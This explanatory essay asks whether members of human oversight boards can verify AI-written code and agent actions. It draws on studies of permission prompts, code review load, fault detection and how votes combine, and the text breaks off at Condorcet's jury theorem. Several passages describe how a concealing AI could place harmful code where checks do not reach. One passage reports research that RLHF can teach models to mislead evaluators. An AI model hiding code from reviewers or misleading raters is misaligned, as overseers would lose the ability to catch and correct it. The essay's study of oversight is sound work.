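# Can human overseers verify the AI actions they approve? The limits of full inspection and the alternatives

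## What overseers approve, and what it takes to verify it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does, judge it, and can stop or correct it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires that people be able to oversee, intervene in and interrupt high-risk systems, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). Oversight became harder when AI systems went from answering questions to acting. An AI agent takes a goal in ordinary language and chooses its own steps towards it. It edits files, runs commands on a computer and fetches data, and can work for hours without human input.

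One way to keep a powerful agent in check is to require the consent of a group of people, called an oversight body, before anything the agent produces takes effect. The strictest standard for the body's members is the every-member rule, which requires each of them to be able to inspect and understand the code of whatever the body authorises. The rule is attractive, but it may be unworkable now that AI systems write code faster than anybody reads it.

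*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control" from "oversight", terms that regulators tend to use interchangeably. Control, in the paper's usage, covers the technical and operational measures that prevent failures before or while a system runs, such as programmed limits or a sandbox, which restricts the files, networks and tools an agent can reach. Oversight means reviewing what the system did, or governing it, in order to find failures, repair them and give managers a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight that is meant to prevent failures has to work through a control.

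A body has a veto if the agent needs its consent to act, but many committees only advise. ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* advised ARC Evals, the AI-testing group now called METR, on its most dangerous experiments. Its members could criticise the group in public but could not bind it. If they misunderstood an experiment, they gave bad advice. When a body with a veto misunderstands a proposed action and approves it, the action goes ahead.

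### From a single command to a whole system

A computer program is written as lines of text, and a large product contains thousands of files that call on one another. Programmers normally alter it by submitting a proposed change, called a pull request, rather than overwriting the working version. A colleague compares the old and new lines side by side, asks questions, demands corrections, and either merges the change into the main version or rejects it. This process, called code review, depends on the reader and the writer being different people because whoever wrote the code wants to see it merged, as Sumner (2026) points out in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*.

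A permission prompt comes earlier and covers much less. Halfway through a task, the agent needs to run one command, such as deleting a folder or installing software. It stops, shows the command and waits for a yes or a no. Many commands never reach the person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement: one set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another allows low-risk ones, and the person sees the rest.

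An approval prompt may show the person very little of what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of the command "python3 setup.py", which runs a file named setup.py. The command looks routine, and the prompt shows none of the file's contents, so anyone who approves it is approving whatever the file contains. The paper analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and traced 31 of them partly to prompts that did not give the user enough information to decide. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched the prompts off.

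An overseer can also approve larger things, such as a plan, in which the agent lists its intended steps, or a set of permissions, which lets the agent use certain folders, websites and tools without asking again. The largest is a whole system. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority, and checkpoints at which developers must argue that their system is safe before starting the next stage of development.

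What approvers are asked to approve determines how much they can know. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the prompts in commercial products and finds that plans and side-by-side displays of changed files inform people best, but most prompts in use show a single raw command on one line. Approving a plan or a set of permissions requires fewer decisions than approving each small item, but it tells the approver hardly anything about the specific lines of code that will later run. The every-member rule fits code changes most naturally because the item being approved is itself code. Applied to a command, the rule would require every member to open and read setup.py.

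### Approval without verification

Approving something means permitting it, while verifying it means confirming through one's own check that it has the properties claimed for it. People can do either without the other, and most oversight procedures record only the approval.

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) argues that if a procedure only requires a person to approve or reject, someone who understands nothing can satisfy it. The paper objects to approvals whose grounds nobody could recover afterwards, not to brief approvals as such, since a one-word yes may follow an hour of real thought.

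For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who work with AI agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default, even though many of the requests concern their own machines. A third also said they had grown less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves.

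The same paper cites a figure that users approve 93% of the prompts from Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a careful reader would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, gives stronger evidence of poor oversight. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do.

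High stakes do not guarantee scrutiny either. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites 2024 reports that officers using AI-assisted targeting in war approved the system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds. They mostly confirmed one demographic characteristic, without examining or understanding how the system had classified the person.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names four things an approver needs in order to verify an action: evidence they can use, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in, and some way to change the outcome. Manheim and Homewood put the ability to detect a failure before everything else. Official policies often take that ability for granted. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers, and concluded that people generally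 cannot perform the functions those policies assign to them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also reports that its author's own approval queue failed when the author audited it against a list of what an approver needs.

Approving a result without checking it can be worse than not approving it at all, because people who later rely on the result become less careful. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, warns that human sign-off is the step where an unchecked result is most likely to start looking like a checked one.

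### The every-member rule

The every-member rule is an attempt to make verification part of the vote again. It seems to have no canonical statement, so it is best to treat it as a position someone might hold and to present the strongest case for it.

Take a board of five on which only one member can read code. The other four will listen to her, and they would be foolish not to. But then the five votes contain one judgement, and anyone who bribes, threatens or fools the expert has the whole board. An AI system that wanted to slip something through would have to persuade one person. Under the every-member rule it would have to get past five people, each of whom looks at the code itself and not at a colleague's summary. (How many of the five must say yes is a separate matter.)

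Another argument for the rule is that it would make responsibility harder to avoid. A member who could not have understood the change can say afterwards that she relied on the expert, and the expert can say that the board decided. Neither excuse works if every member was able to inspect what she signed. The rule would also put some pressure on whoever writes the code to keep it clear, because the board could not pass a change too complicated for its members to follow.

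One weakness of the rule is its wording, which requires only that members be *able* to inspect. The practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues worked in software and could presumably read most of the commands in front of them, yet a fifth approved by default. To work, the rule has to require that members actually inspect.

Its nearest official equivalent is *dual authorization*, a term from security practice. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as a system in which at least two authorised people must act together, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures". But the entry concerns access to guarded resources, where the correct procedure is usually short and known beforehand, whereas a board reviewing a new program has no correct version to compare it with.

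Another related proposal appears in old forum debates about superhuman AI. Some participants wanted to limit such a system to answering questions, and to act on an answer only if people found it comprehensible, sane and morally acceptable. One defender argued that an answer that looked fine but led to disaster would almost never arise by chance, so the only remaining dangers were deception and overseers who failed at their job. The point about chance is fair, but for a board those two dangers are most of the problem.

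In November 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a memo on what a trustworthy project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need, later published as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). He counts the command of such a project as adequate only if all members of the governing board are "fully aware of the difficulty and danger of alignment", the task of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. A person can understand that danger without reading any code. For technical matters, Yudkowsky instead wants a technical lead with practically unlimited standing in the organisation, and a board that will not object if the technical leadership keeps the means ready to erase the disks.

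MIRI's 2017 strategy summary, which Rob Bensinger quotes in the discussion under Yudkowsky's memo, comes closer to the code. Under that strategy, developers should modify an AGI system only in ways that preserve their ability to give a full account of what each part is doing and why the parts together are safe. This duty falls on the people who build the system and work with it every day, and extending it to a board would be a much larger demand.

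Manheim and Homewood would doubt that the demand makes sense. They hold that people can test the code changes an AI model makes to a complex system, or have them formally guaranteed, but that real-time human oversight of those changes is "not meaningful", because even the system's active developers very often do not understand what a change will do. If they are right, a board member with unlimited time could read every line and still not know what she was approving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes the milder view that people need not review every action or understand every computation, provided that automated checks and bounded permissions keep consequential actions within limits people can assess. This may well be sensible, but it gives up the purpose of the rule, since a member who relies on an automated check depends on whoever built it.

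### A board of five and 500,000 lines

Suppose a five-member board must decide whether to authorise a change written by an AI system. The change has 500,000 lines in 5,000 files. One file is harmful, meaning that any member who understood it would vote no, but the members do not know it exists. The every-member rule requires each of them to read the whole change, a total of 2.5 million lines for one decision.

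The size is realistic. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's model Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at a time. The job took eleven days, and the finished change added 1,009,272 lines. At their fastest, when Sumner says none of the code worked yet, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that pace, the board's 500,000 lines would take under six and a half hours.

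Two more copies of Claude reviewed every line, with instructions to find faults, and Bun's test suite ran over a million checks on each of several operating systems. The method did not include a person reading the whole change. Sumner read through outputs as they came, confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the change. He has an interest in the project's success because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, but he disclosed that the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and then broke. The team has since fixed them all.

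One of the 19 shows how an honest error gets through. Programmers compile software in a debug version for their own use and a release version for everyone else. In Zig, a certain kind of self-check runs in both versions. The Rust form that Claude chose looks almost the same in the code but runs only in the debug version. One such check contained a step that added a file to a list. The debug version worked, but the release version left out that step, which broke a feature for some users.

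The fault was there by accident, and it became apparent when the feature stopped working. An author who deliberately hides harmful code, whether that author is the AI system or a person who has tampered with it, can study the checks and put the code where they do not reach, such as in a gap between the version people test and the version they use. The code also need not break anything afterwards, because it is doing what its author wanted.

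A check can therefore work well against errors but poorly against concealment. Manheim and Homewood observe that human reviewers miss mistakes because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding needed to catch a given kind of failure. More review helps only with fallibility, and a competent concealer will target what the reviewers do not understand. The 19 regressions are only the faults that came to light, so they are little evidence of how the same procedure would have fared against an author who was hiding faults.

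The board's harmful file could be an error or deliberate concealment. If it is an error, it might delete customer records under a rare combination of settings that nobody thought to try. If it is concealment, it might send passwords to an outsider while its name and summary suggest routine housekeeping. The example makes the board's task easier by keeping the harm in one file. A deliberate attempt to hide the harm could also spread it over several files, none of which looks wrong when read alone.

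## How much people can read, and what they miss

Suppose a careful reader gets through 300 lines of unfamiliar code an hour. This figure is only illustrative, and real speeds vary a lot with the reader and the code. Each of the board's five members would need about 1,670 hours to read the 500,000 lines, or nearly ten months of 40-hour weeks with no other duties. Together they would spend about 8,300 hours on one decision.

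The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed reading speed. Each member would still need a month at 3,000 lines an hour, which is almost a line a second and hardly counts as inspection. At its peak, the Bun port produced code about 260 times faster than a member reads at 300 lines an hour.

The every-member rule requires each member to inspect everything, so the board can't reduce anyone's reading by dividing up the files or adding people, as a team normally would. A sixth member would add another 1,670 hours of reading, and the board would still have to wait for its slowest reader.

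A member who sets aside 20 hours a week can read 6,000 lines. The rule therefore can't work for everything an AI system writes, but it could work for a short program that rarely changes, such as the code that enforces an agent's permissions, provided somebody keeps that code short.

### Output has already outgrown review

At companies that rely heavily on AI agents, output per programmer has risen fast. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. (Elsewhere the article gives 2021–2025 as the baseline, so the multiple is rough.) Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Reviewers still have to read all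 of that code, including the parts that add little. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what happens to review when developers use AI to write code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal that within twelve months engineers would use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company did not cap the use of its AI coding tools.

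By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. Across the company, the number of pull requests had risen 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much reading the every-member rule would require at such a company. If every request were of median size, one developer would now produce about 2,700 changed lines a month. Reading them at 300 lines an hour would take nine hours, up from two and a half in early 2025. The true reading time is probably higher, because a few huge changes add many lines without raising the median. A board member who did nothing but read could keep up with 17 or 18 developers, but the company has several hundred.

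The company coped by letting more pull requests skip human review. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human reviews were also less often substantive, which He and colleagues define as including a comment that a person wrote. The share of requests with a substantive review fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share with silent approvals held steady at about half. The median reviewer still produced about three commented reviews a month but roughly doubled the number of silent approvals.

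Those three commented reviews a month are probably the most useful number in the paper for anyone designing an oversight body, because the number didn't change when each reviewer's load doubled. This doesn't prove that people stopped reading, since a reviewer can read carefully and approve without commenting. There is also some evidence that reviewers don't approve AI-written code without scrutiny. Among requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. Reviewers seem to have taken the work seriously but got to a smaller share of it.

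The company's records show no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. claim only that this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reversals and quick fixes miss incidents, slow defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. An oversight body should claim even less, and shouldn't conclude that human review was mostly ceremony, because deliberately hidden code need not break anything, and the reversal rate would look the same with the board's harmful file in place.

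This was one unusually enthusiastic company, but developers elsewhere describe the same problem. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. More than half (55%) found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and only 2% said that reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging. While 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding.

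The exact percentages deserve limited weight. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the paid survey platform Prolific, and did not aim for a representative sample. They discarded 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, rushed or otherwise suspect. All the answers were self-reported.

### Why checking stays expensive

An economic model in Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, gives a reason to expect the gap to widen. It assigns two costs to every task. Put into words, the equations are:

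*Cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)*

*Cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience*

Doubling the computing power halves the first cost, but computing power doesn't appear in the equation for the second, the cost of verifying. Experience lowers the cost of verifying, but people accumulate it slowly, and it also raises their wages. If an expert who checks twice as fast charges more than twice as much per hour, checking becomes more expensive as experts improve.

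The time a mistake takes to surface ranges from milliseconds, for an error that a compiler reports, to years, for a bad venture-capital investment. Catalini and colleagues treat this delay as a cost because whoever approved the work is answerable for the mistake until it surfaces. A file that deletes customer records under a rare combination of settings belongs at the slow end of that range.

In the model, a company can safely hand a task to an AI agent if automating it costs less than paying a person and verifying the result costs less than the company is willing to spend on safety. As computing power grows, more tasks meet the first condition but not the second. The paper calls this difference the *measurability gap*. It predicts that companies will deploy the unverified work anyway, because they keep the gains while much of the risk falls on others.

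They also expect the supply of checkers to shrink. People become experts by doing routine work early in their careers, and AI systems take over routine work first. An oversight body that needs five members who can read difficult code may therefore find them harder to recruit in ten years than today.

All of this is theory, and its main conclusion follows almost directly from leaving computing power out of the second equation. Anyone who believes that AI tools will make human checkers much faster would include it. Once someone turns a check into something a machine can run and score, such as a software test, the model counts it as production, and its cost falls along with everything else. Verification in the model is therefore only the checking that nobody has managed to automate. This makes the argument more a claim that some checking will resist automation than a forecast that checking will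 stay expensive, and how much will resist is an open question.

Catalini and colleagues also distinguish understanding from capacity. A person who can judge the work of one agent may be unable to judge the work of a hundred agents at once. This matters for the board because choosing better-qualified members solves only the problem of understanding.

### One dangerous command

The calculations so far assume that a member who reads the harmful file will notice the harm. The measurements don't support this, and the worst results come from permission prompts.

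The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts for many users. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

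The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check, an AI classifier that examines each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier would have allowed.

So the testers and the classifier caught 137 of the same commands and missed 110 of the same ones. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught.

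Testers also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to each request after approving many harmless ones. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving requests quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain all the misses, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

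Anthropic was testing its own product, so it has an interest in the result. It also published no false-alarm rate for the experiment, meaning the share of harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so readers can't properly judge the 89% without that rate. The human result is easier to interpret, because 13.6% is poor whatever the false-alarm rate.

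A more serious objection to the human figure is that the testers were not working on their own projects. They had nothing to lose if a command wiped a folder, and a programmer at her own machine might read commands more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so they should have been easier to catch than those of someone trying to slip one through, who would choose a command that looked routine.

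What people do on their own machines gives little sign of much greater care. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, though they reject plans far more often. Like the earlier figure of 93%, the approval rate proves little by itself. The number of people who have stopped looking is more revealing:

- 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.
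- A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.
- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands through. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice permits nearly everything.

The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% under the automated check. These users were working on their own projects, but they had also chosen their own settings, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

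It would be unfair to blame all this on laziness. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and a proper check takes thirty seconds. A user who checks every prompt without error will then spend more than eight hours for each dangerous one she finds. Few people would keep that up, and it isn't obvious that they should for low-stakes work.

Members of an oversight body would presumably be more conscientious and better informed about the risks than the average user, but the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that neither quality helps as much as one would hope. About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference is small enough that it could easily be chance.

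Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. Yudkowsky wanted every member of a governing board to be fully aware of the danger. That may well be necessary, but awareness does not seem to make people read more closely.

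Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without examining them, including destructive commands and the reading of secret files. Perhaps having something concrete to look at helps, or perhaps careful people both compare versions and examine actions.

### Faults that look right

Code review gives people more information than a one-line prompt, and they do better at it, though still not well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent to complete six short tasks each, with each task requiring a single function. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it contained a fault that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two, the code passed the checks but contained a silent fault, which broke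 a less obvious requirement or caused a failure in an unusual case. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Rates for individual faults ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose to plant.

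Participants' average confidence was nearly the same whether they resolved a silent fault or missed it. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the fault in place, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent longer on the task when they resolved the fault, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Participants who resolved a fault also spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A board that wants to know how well a member inspected something would learn more from how long she took than from how confident she is.

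A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the difference remained after adjusting for the difficulty of each task. If the result holds up, a body that relies on drills to keep its members alert would need to run them very often.

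Reviewers may miss problems partly because they overestimate how well they understand the code. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) observes that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will fail. Someone reviewing an AI-written change that has already passed its tests can approve it when she only thinks she understands it. Spinellis describes an experiment in which researchers tested how well students could explain devices such as a can opener or a sewing machine. People tend to think they understand such devices far better than they do, and he suspects the same is true of code.

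He adds that human programmers make mistakes, such as a slip or a rule applied in the wrong place, that another person can often catch by thinking differently. A language model instead generates the most probable continuation of a text, so its faulty code tends to look like correct code. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems more than they deserve and to check less as a result, adds to the problem. It leads people to accept wrong suggestions and to overlook problems that the system failed to raise, such as a missing test.

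Spinellis argues from general psychology and offers no measurements of code review. Still, his account fits the experiment fairly well, since participants were often confident but wrong, and the less skilled did worse. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers also cited difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code.

There may also be a simpler reason, unrelated to how language models work. Compilers and tests remove the obvious faults before a person sees the code, so the faults that remain are the ones that are hard to see. If so, better tools will lower the share of remaining faults that people detect, even if they read as carefully as before.

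### Training on human approval

A more worrying possibility is that AI systems learn to make the kinds of mistake that people miss. Developers train many models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This rewards whatever raters approve of, including mistakes that look correct to them.

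Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model on human feedback can make its wrong outputs more convincing without anyone intending it. They used two small models, now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote short programs. Human evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. The training hardly improved correctness, but evaluators approved more of the wrong outputs. For wrong programs, the share approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For wrong answers, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. After training, the programming model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators thought to write. Its faulty programs from before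 training had typically failed the first test.

That result is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that much of the effect may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. They fixed the bugs in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims.

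The programming experiment looks odd even as its designers describe it. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The model predictably learned to pass simple tests and little else. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they reran only one setting. The danger remains plausible, but the 2024 paper is no longer good evidence of how large it is.

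The criticism applies less to the programming figure from before the training, because the evaluators were judging code from a model that had not yet gone through the disputed step. The evaluators were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. They earned more for correct judgements, and they could run each program and write their own tests, but they still approved 29.6% of the wrong programs. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably because their only job was to decide whether each program was right, while the testers were trying to get something else done.

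The students were also slow, spending about nine minutes on each program. One program printed in the paper is about fifteen lines long. At that length, they read roughly 100 lines an hour, a third of the speed assumed for the board. At the students' pace, each board member would need 5,000 hours to read the 500,000 lines, or nearly two and a half years of full-time work. If members also made errors at the students' rate, one who reached the harmful file would still approve it about three times in ten, even if the fault were a mistake that nobody had tried to hide.

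## What several reviewers add, and how their votes combine

A reviewer who misses most harmful items may still be worth having as one of five. Suppose each board member catches a harmful item with probability 0.136, the rate at which Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. That rate comes from permission prompts and says little about reading code, so it serves only to illustrate how votes combine. Suppose also that any member may block the item, and that the members' errors are independent, meaning that one member's miss tells us nothing about whether the next will miss too. The item then gets through only if all five miss it:

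*Chance that the board catches the item = 1 − 0.864⁵ ≈ 52%*

Each additional member helps less, because she contributes only when all the earlier members have missed the item. The second member adds about 12 percentage points and the fifth fewer than 8. The board would need about fifteen such members to match the 89% that Anthropic's automated check caught. If all five members were as inattentive as the testers who had already seen 50 prompts, each would catch 5% and the board would catch only 23%.

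The every-member rule doesn't guarantee even this gain, because it doesn't specify how many objections block an item. If three of the five members must object, the board catches about 2% of harmful items, far fewer than one member deciding alone.

Letting any member block an item also produces more false alarms. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts, though nobody has measured how many of those rejections were mistaken. If each board member wrongly objected to 3% of harmless items, the board would block 14% of them.

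| Who decides | Harmful items blocked | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 13.6% | 3% |
| Five independent members, any one may block | 52% | 14% |
| Five independent members, three must object | 2% | 0.03% |
| Five members who always make the same errors, any one may block | 13.6% | 3% |

If one item in a thousand is harmful, a board that considers 10,000 items will stop about five of the ten harmful ones and about 1,400 harmless ones. Each member will have raised about 220 mistaken objections for every correct one. Her colleagues may well stop taking her objections seriously, and she may stop raising them. The board also takes five times as many hours to read the items as a single reviewer would, but catches less than four times as many harmful ones.

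### When members miss the same things

The 52% depends on independence. If all five overlook the same items, the board catches 13.6% and four of its members contribute nothing. Real boards presumably fall somewhere in between. For two reviewers who each have detection rate *p*, the standard formula is:

*Chance that both miss = (1 − p)² + ρ × p × (1 − p)*

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two always err together. With more than two reviewers, the correlation between pairs doesn't settle the answer. In one simple model, the five members behave like a single person on a share ρ of the items and independently on the rest. The board's detection rate is then:

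*ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × (1 − (1 − p)⁵)*

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 33%, while a model in which items range smoothly from easy to hard gives 28%.

Even a slight correlation can be expensive. If Anthropic's testers had erred independently of the classifier, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, but they caught 6. Yet the correlation between the two sets of errors works out at only about 0.09. A second checker helps only with what the first one missed, and those items tend to be harder for everyone. (AI reviewers can share blind spots with one another too.)

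Members can make the same errors without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think that votes are statistically independent just because nobody influences anybody else. Secret ballots prevent direct influence, but votes can still have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, or a noisy room. If one voter is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

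The votes of an oversight body's members would have many common causes. The members may have learned programming from similar courses, and would then share many of the same skills and gaps in knowledge. They may also all start from the same summary of the change. If it describes the harmful file as routine housekeeping, all five will probably spend less time on that file.

Deference makes detection even less likely. The encyclopedia describes a model with an "opinion leader", whose judgement every other member copies with a fixed probability. Suppose the leader on the board of five is no better than anyone else, and each of the other four copies her half the time. If she catches the harmful item, the board blocks it. If she misses it, each of the others has a 93% chance of missing it, up from 86%. Overall, the board's detection rate falls from 52% to 35%.

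Members may also read less carefully because they assume that somebody else has looked, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. This lowers each member's detection rate, so the board catches fewer harmful items even if members' errors remain independent. If having four colleagues halved each member's rate to 6.8%, the board would catch 30% of harmful items. If it cut the rate to about 3%, five members would do no better than one member who knew she was reviewing alone.

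### One, two or four code reviewers

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) gives some idea of how much extra reviewers help in practice. The researchers followed a project at Lucent Technologies for 18 months while professional developers wrote a compiler for a telephone switching system, with over 55,000 lines of new code. Each time a piece was ready, usually about 300 lines, the researchers randomly chose whether it would get one, two or four reviewers and drew them at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces went to two separate teams. The reviewers read the code alone, wrote down every suspected defect, and then met to agree on a list.

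In a study of 88 inspections, two reviewers found more defects than one. The researchers dropped single-reviewer inspections partway through because they worked so poorly. But four reviewers found no more defects than two did, although they took significantly more working hours. Two teams of two did no better than one team of four.

This is odd, because the reviewers rarely found the same defects. In the typical inspection, the defects they had noted before meeting didn't overlap at all. Reviewers in teams of four also each found about as many defects as those in teams of two, so they don't seem to have slacked off because others were reading. Four people who each find different defects at the same rate should find about twice as many as two.

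Porter and colleagues suspect that the meetings cancelled the larger teams' advantage. Across all inspections, teams discarded about 26% of the issues that reviewers had written down, and teams of four discarded more than teams of two. Much of this was probably justified, since only 13% of the issues noted in private reading turned out to be real defects that affected how the code worked. But the larger teams may also have discarded some real defects. Reviewers first found 30% of the defects in meetings, but larger teams gained no more from meeting than smaller ones.

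The experiment is nearly thirty years old and included only 13 inspections by teams of four, too few to rule out a difference. The researchers didn't know how many defects the code contained, so they compared the number found per thousand lines rather than the share caught. They also didn't test whether reviewers could find defects that someone was trying to hide. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a board of five would get the full benefit of five readers.

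Low overlap between members' findings can also give a chair false comfort. If each member raises different problems, the likelier explanation is that many more problems remain, not that the members bring different perspectives. People who miss most problems will rarely find the same ones, even if their errors are independent. For example, two independent reviewers who each catch 13.6% of defects will together miss about three-quarters of them, and only about 7% of the defects they do find will be found by both.

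It is more encouraging that the reviewers did not slack, though the conditions were unusual. Each reviewer had to submit her own form saying when she had read and what she had found, and a researcher attended nearly every meeting. An oversight body could copy the forms at little expense. It would also make sense for members to submit objections before they meet, and for each objection to stand unless the member who made it withdraws it.

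The typical inspection took about 22 person-hours per thousand lines, counting both the reading and the meeting. At that rate, the board's 500,000 lines would take 11,000 person-hours, compared with the 8,300 estimated earlier for reading alone.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for giving a decision to many people dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published his jury theorem. It concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. The theorem makes two assumptions:

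- Each member is more likely than not to be right, and all are equally likely to be right.
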